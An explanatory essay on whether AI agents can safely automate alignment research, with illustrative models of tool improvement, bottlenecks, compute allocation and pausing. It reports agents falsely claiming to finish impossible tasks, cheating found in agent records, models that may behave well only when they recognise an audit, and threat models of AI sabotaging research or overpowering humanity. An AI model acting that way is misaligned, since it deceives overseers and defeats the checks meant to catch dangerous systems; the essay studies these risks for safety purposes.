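Bowkis and colleagues think that AI agents' mistakes on fuzzy tasks will be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training rewards an agent for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested. In most fields, later work would eventually expose such errors, but in alignment a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed them.

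The evidence that Bowkis and colleagues cite from current models only partly supports this. They report that GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished an impossible coding task 29 percent of the time. These false claims were easy to detect because the testers knew that the task couldn't be done. It is much harder to measure whether agents also make many errors that nobody detects.

One reply is that checking research is often easier than doing it. Kirgis's study gives some support for this, since the AI reviewers identified problems that the agents couldn't solve. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. One of the outside AI reviewing tools also recommended accepting early drafts. And checking isn't always easier, since someone can confirm that an agent calculated an honesty score correctly without knowing whether the score predicts how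 a much more capable model will behave.

A second reply is to start with the parts that people can check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that this could work, though he sees many ways to fail. He is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof. Agents could do a huge amount of this research, including experiments on how to supervise AI systems and detect deception. People could then use the results to automate the more conceptual research safely. Chen and colleagues' experiment is a small example of the first step, because it turned part of a vague problem into ten faults with scores.

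It is difficult to combine separate results into an overall conclusion, which can be badly wrong even if each result is sound on its own terms. Suppose that five tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the misses are independent, all five tests will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all miss it, the risk is at least 5 percent, or 5,000 times as high. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AIs do the research, since copies of one model have the same training and may have the same blind spots.

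AI can also help check this work. Claude found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 records, which were more than anyone could have read in full. This worked partly because the agents still tended to mention their cheating in their written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models might not. Several AI systems that question one another's work could catch more errors than a single reviewer, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of this kind can handle evidence with shared flaws.

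The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis's argument as a reason for choosing faults that have benchmarks, and they accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The remaining dispute is over how much of alignment people can turn into tasks with trustworthy scores, which no experiment so far has measured. Carlsmith's approach depends on that share being large, or at least large enough to help with the rest.

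### More capable systems

These experiments can't show how well AIs would do at alignment research on systems much more capable than those tested. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score 156 and 158 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so the gap was tiny when one trained the other. The gap was wider in the weak-teacher experiment, but both models were small, and people had the correct answers for measuring success. They might not have such answers for a system that knew more than any person.

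A more capable model might also recognise an audit and behave well only during the audit. In some of their runs, Chen and colleagues rejected models that seemed more aware of being tested, but they could detect this awareness only if a model showed it in conversation. They also note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Some faults may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, so an agent would have no score to improve. Others may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, which would slow the research however capable the researcher was. Chen and colleagues' five agents got through about 150 methods in 48 hours because each method took only about half an hour to train and could be scored quickly. If testing a remedy took two days, the agents would have had time for only five attempts.

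## When an improving tool rescues a schedule

Better tools can bring a project's finishing date forward by centuries or hardly at all, depending on how fast they improve and how much of the work they do. A simple made-up model illustrates this. It is not a published result, and it accounts only for a project's funding and prices.

### How falling costs change the finishing date

Suppose a project has to produce *W* units of work, such as bases of DNA. Each unit costs *c* at the start, the project spends *B* a year, and the unit cost halves every *h* years. After *t* years a unit costs *c* × 2^(−*t*/*h*), so the project is producing (*B*/*c*) × 2^(*t*/*h*) units a year. Adding up this output from the start until time *T* gives the work done so far:

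(*B* × *h* / (*c* × ln 2)) × (2^(*T*/*h*) − 1)

The project finishes when this equals *W*. Solving for *T* gives the completion time:

*T* = *h* × log₂(1 + *W* × *c* × ln 2 / (*B* × *h*))

An example modeled on the genome project has three billion bases to sequence, a starting cost of $10 a base and a budget of $100 million a year.

| Halving time of the cost | Time to finish | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
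| The cost never falls | 300 years | $30 billion |
| 3.68 years | 21.5 years | $2.15 billion |
| 1.84 years | 12.6 years | $1.26 billion |

The last row's close match to the HGP's twelve and a half years isn't an independent test of the model, because the halving time of 1.84 years is the one that takes the cost from $10 to nine cents over the HGP's actual duration. The $100 million is a round number, and the HGP's real spending on sequencing started lower and rose steeply.

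Most of the work gets done near the end. In the 12.6-year case, only about 9 percent of the genome has been sequenced at the halfway point. At that average pace, the whole project would take 73 years. The HGP was in a similar position in 1998, with about 5 percent finished.

A failing project can look the same at first, though. If the cost stopped falling after eight years, the project would take about 20 years instead of 12.6, but its output over those first eight years would be the same.

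Misjudging the size of the job matters less than misjudging the halving time. Doubling *W* adds 1.8 years to the 12.6, and even a tenfold increase adds only six, while doubling the halving time adds nine. This is encouraging for alignment research, since nobody knows how much work it will take. But it helps only if the tool can produce what the work requires and people can tell when they have enough of it.

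### Whether to wait for better tools

If 91 percent of the work happens in the second half, perhaps a project should skip the first half. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) makes this argument about large computations, partly as a joke. It considers a researcher who can afford one computer, when the speed available for a given price doubles every 18 months.

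If computer speed doubles every 18 months, a job that takes *N* months on today's computer takes *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months on one bought *s* months from now. The total time, including the wait, is *s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18). Waiting shortens the total only if *N* is more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. The best wait for a longer job is about 26 × ln(*N*/26) months. A 41-month job finishes soonest if it starts after about a year. It then takes about 26 months and finishes about three months sooner than if it had started immediately.

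This result depends on the researcher buying only once. The genome-like project gets another $100 million every year, and spending the first year's money doesn't prevent it from using better machines in the tenth. If it can't save unspent money, waiting always makes it finish later. But skipping the first 6.3 years would delay completion by less than three months and cut the total cost almost in half.

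If the project can save, waiting may even be the better strategy, because it could put all its money aside and pay to sequence the whole genome at once after 9.2 years. No real laboratory could do this, because it would have to go from nothing to full production overnight, and the HGP's centres seldom more than tripled their output in a year.

Waiting also works only if costs fall without the project's help. If they fall because people use and improve the tools, a project that waits six years will still pay $10 a base. The HGP was between these two cases, since it helped to develop its own tools. A trend can also end. *Simulations* (2012), which makes a similar calculation for scientific computing, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

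AI systems will probably keep improving whether or not alignment researchers use them, because companies build them mainly for other purposes. That makes the case for waiting stronger than it was for sequencing. One of Carlsmith's worries in *AI for AI safety* is "premature effort", meaning that people might waste time on work that slightly better systems would have made much easier. But researchers also have to learn which kinds of AI output they can trust and prepare good tests, and they can't do either just by waiting for a better model.

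People who fund AI safety face the same choice with their capital. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively conclude that funders should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3 percent. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5 percent, even if AI as capable as people arrives early. These rates differ too much to decide from either model when a particular programme should start.

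### Work that the tool doesn't speed up

Suppose AI makes 80 percent of a project's work 50 times as fast and leaves the other 20 percent unchanged. A 100-day project then takes 20 + 80/50 = 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times as fast. If AI speeds up only half of the work by the same factor, the project takes 51 days, which is about twice as fast. If a tool makes a fraction *p* of the work *S* times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*S*). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

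Once a tool is this fast, making it faster achieves little. Increasing the tool's speed-up from 50-fold to 500-fold would raise the overall speed-up in the first case only from 4.6 to about 5. Extending the tool to more of the work helps much more. If a tool goes from helping with half of the job to helping with 80 percent, the overall speed-up rises from about 2 to 4.6, even if the tool gets no faster.

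Bottlenecks do even more harm in a long project, because the part that doesn't get cheaper eventually makes up nearly all of the cost. In the next table, part of the $10 cost of a base stays fixed and the rest halves every 1.84 years. The genome and budget are the same as before.

| Part of the cost that never falls | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 years |
| 10 cents | 14.2 years |
| $1 | 36 years |
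| All $10 | 300 years |

A fixed cost of $1 nearly triples the time the project takes, but it would be easy to overlook in the first year or two because it is only a tenth of the starting price. The HGP had some protection against this because finishing also became cheaper and the project left out the hardest regions.

In alignment research, the slow part is likely to include checking results and judging what they imply about more capable systems. Nobody seems to have measured how large that part is, so the 80 and 50 percent above are only examples. The share could also change, for instance if AI reviewers prove reliable enough to do some of the checking.

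### A deadline that moves with the tool

The HGP's deadline was a fixed date, 2005, which better sequencing machines could not bring forward. An alignment programme may instead have to finish before AI systems become capable enough to be dangerous. Its tools are those same systems or closely related ones, so improvements in the tools could also bring the deadline closer.

Suppose the danger arrives when the tool is *K* times as productive as it is now. Productivity doubles every *h* years, so this takes *h* × log₂ *K* years. At that time 2^(*T*/*h*) equals *K*, and the amount of work the programme has done is

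(*B* × *h* / (*c* × ln 2)) × (*K* − 1)

Halving *h* therefore halves the work done before the danger arrives. The programme goes through the same series of tools, and each tool does as much work per month as before, but the programme has half as many months with each.

This example uses a threshold of *K* = 16 and a job that would take 15 years with today's tools. The table measures work in years of output at today's productivity.

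| | Tool doubles every year | Tool doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Danger arrives after | 4 years | 2 years |
| Work done by then | 21.6 years' worth | 10.8 years' worth |
| Time needed for the whole job | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |

With the faster tool, the programme would finish more than a year sooner but miss a deadline it would have met with the slower one, because the deadline would come earlier by even more. When the deadline is fixed, a shorter halving time always helps, as it did in the genome example.

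This is an argument against counting on rapid improvement to rescue the schedule, not against using AI for alignment research, because a programme that kept today's tools would do only four years' worth of work in the first case and two in the second. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports a similar worry among AI researchers. The fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it came up in 17 interview transcripts.

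The sharp threshold is a simplification, and relaxing it weakens the result. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which technology can make each year more dangerous, but richer societies spend more on safety. Faster growth raises the yearly risk until safety catches up, but it can still be worthwhile because society becomes rich enough to invest heavily in safety sooner and so lives through fewer dangerous years.

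In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes two kinds of risk. The risk of having a model of a given capability in the world builds up month by month, while the risk of each step to a stronger model is the same however quickly developers take it. Faster progress shortens exposure to the first risk, but it doesn't reduce the second and leaves less time to prepare for it. The shared-deadline result is therefore most worrying if most of the danger comes from creating new models rather than from existing ones.

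### Larger safety budgets

In the formula, doubling the budget exactly makes up for halving *h*. AI companies could afford to spend more on safety, since it gets such a small share of their computing power, but it is unclear how much extra research the money would buy.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that half of a company's safety learning needs no dedicated compute because it comes from work such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety. Under these assumptions, raising that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Doubling the pace of learning would take a 45 percent share, and giving safety all of the company's compute would increase the pace only 2.74-fold.

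Gan chose these returns for illustration, and real ones could be better. Testing many remedies at once, as agents can do for faults with good benchmarks, may scale almost in proportion to compute, but work that depends on the judgement of a few experienced people may hardly scale at all. Any gain also depends on receiving the larger budget, and OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the compute it was promised.

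If a company takes compute for safety from research on making AI more capable, it also postpones the danger, whereas taking it from customers lets its models improve as fast as before. In Gan's main scenario, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Halving the share of compute for capability research would delay the second stage by about four months. At the allocation Gan examines most closely, a given amount of safety compute removes 25 percent more risk if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, although slower progress also means customers wait longer for better models.

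IFP, a US think tank, proposes making such a transfer conditional. Once automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk, companies would have incentives to move resources into making that research safer or into spreading the benefits of AI more widely. This avoids giving up useful progress too early, but safety research would get the extra resources late, when there may not be time for much of the work that people have to do.

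### Holding capability below the threshold

Stopping just short of the danger threshold would be far more productive than stopping now. In the example with *K* = 16, more than half of all the work before the threshold gets done during the last doubling. Each additional year spent just below the threshold would add nearly 16 years' worth of work at the initial pace, compared with 21.6 for the four years before it.

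Carlsmith calls this region the "sweet spot", where AI systems can greatly improve safety but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. If people can hold AI development back only for a limited time, he sees a case for using that time in the sweet spot. He also warns that the sweet spot might not exist, that AI might pass through it too quickly for anyone to benefit, and that people have good reason to doubt that anyone would follow through on a plan to race ahead and brake at the last moment.

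One way to slow down is to restrict the tool itself. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests letting companies use a model to automate AI research only once the model is perhaps nine months old. If tools double in productivity every year, a nine-month-old model is about 60 percent as productive as the newest. The group says this restriction would also delay when AI systems could sabotage research or shape their successors' goals.

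Gan's risk-ceiling model casts doubt on waiting until the last moment. It uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so its results are scenarios rather than estimates. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed research compute used for safety, cuts that chance to 15 percent, and no later pause does better. Safety knowledge gained early protects against the risks of every later AI system, and a company that pauses late has a more dangerous system during the pause.

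Stronger models may also do better safety research, which favours a later pause. Gan considers a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge no longer applies. In that case, the best time to pause is about nine months into the 18, but the gain over pausing immediately is only about three percentage points. The simple model above favours a late pause much more strongly because it assumes a 16-fold improvement and no danger before the threshold.

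A pause may also be too short. In Gan's scenario, keeping the monthly risk under a chosen limit takes at least 17 months of safety research, even if all compute goes to it. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep the risk under the limit with a delay of 12 months or less. Twelve months is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up.

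Rivals make restraint harder, but not always impossible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a fixed rate. If the leader gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, neither firm can be expected to hold back. When it is high enough, the leader has a selfish reason to wait for safety to catch up. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because one can build a lead before the other reacts.

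Delay has drawbacks even if everyone cooperates. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive now, many of whom will die of diseases that advanced AI might cure. Under many of the assumptions he tries, it is best to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A long pause is unnecessary if safety research is very fast, and it achieves little if the research is very slow. Including future generations' interests would strengthen the case for patience, because they would lose everything in a catastrophe.

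### Tools that help safety more than capabilities

The shared-deadline result depends on the assumption that the tool improves at alignment research at the same rate as it approaches the danger threshold. If its usefulness doubles every *h*ₛ years for safety and every *h*꜀ years for capability, the work done before the threshold is (*B* × *h*ₛ / (*c* × ln 2)) × (*K*^(*h*꜀/*h*ₛ) − 1). The next table keeps the threshold at 16 and the time to reach it at four years.

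| Usefulness for safety doubles every | Work done before the danger arrives |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 184 years' worth |
| 1 year | 21.6 years' worth |
| 2 years | 8.7 years' worth |

A difference in the rate of improvement therefore matters far more than a similar difference in the budget. This supports an older idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls differential technological development. As *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains, society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce risk, which can change the order in which they arrive.

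The nine-month rule could have this effect if it applied only to capability research, which is how Gan models it, and if safety researchers could use the newest systems. Companies would then have to separate the two kinds of research. That is difficult because legitimate safety work can also make AI more capable, and because companies would have a reason to label as much research as they can as safety work.

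Without such a rule, the difference may well go the other way. Carlsmith worries that the abilities needed for safety work will arrive much later than those needed to automate capability research. Agents have done best on problems that can be scored automatically, and capability research seems to have more of these. If AI's usefulness for safety doubled only every two years in the example, the programme would do 8.7 years' worth of work before the danger arrived, little more than half of a 15-year job.
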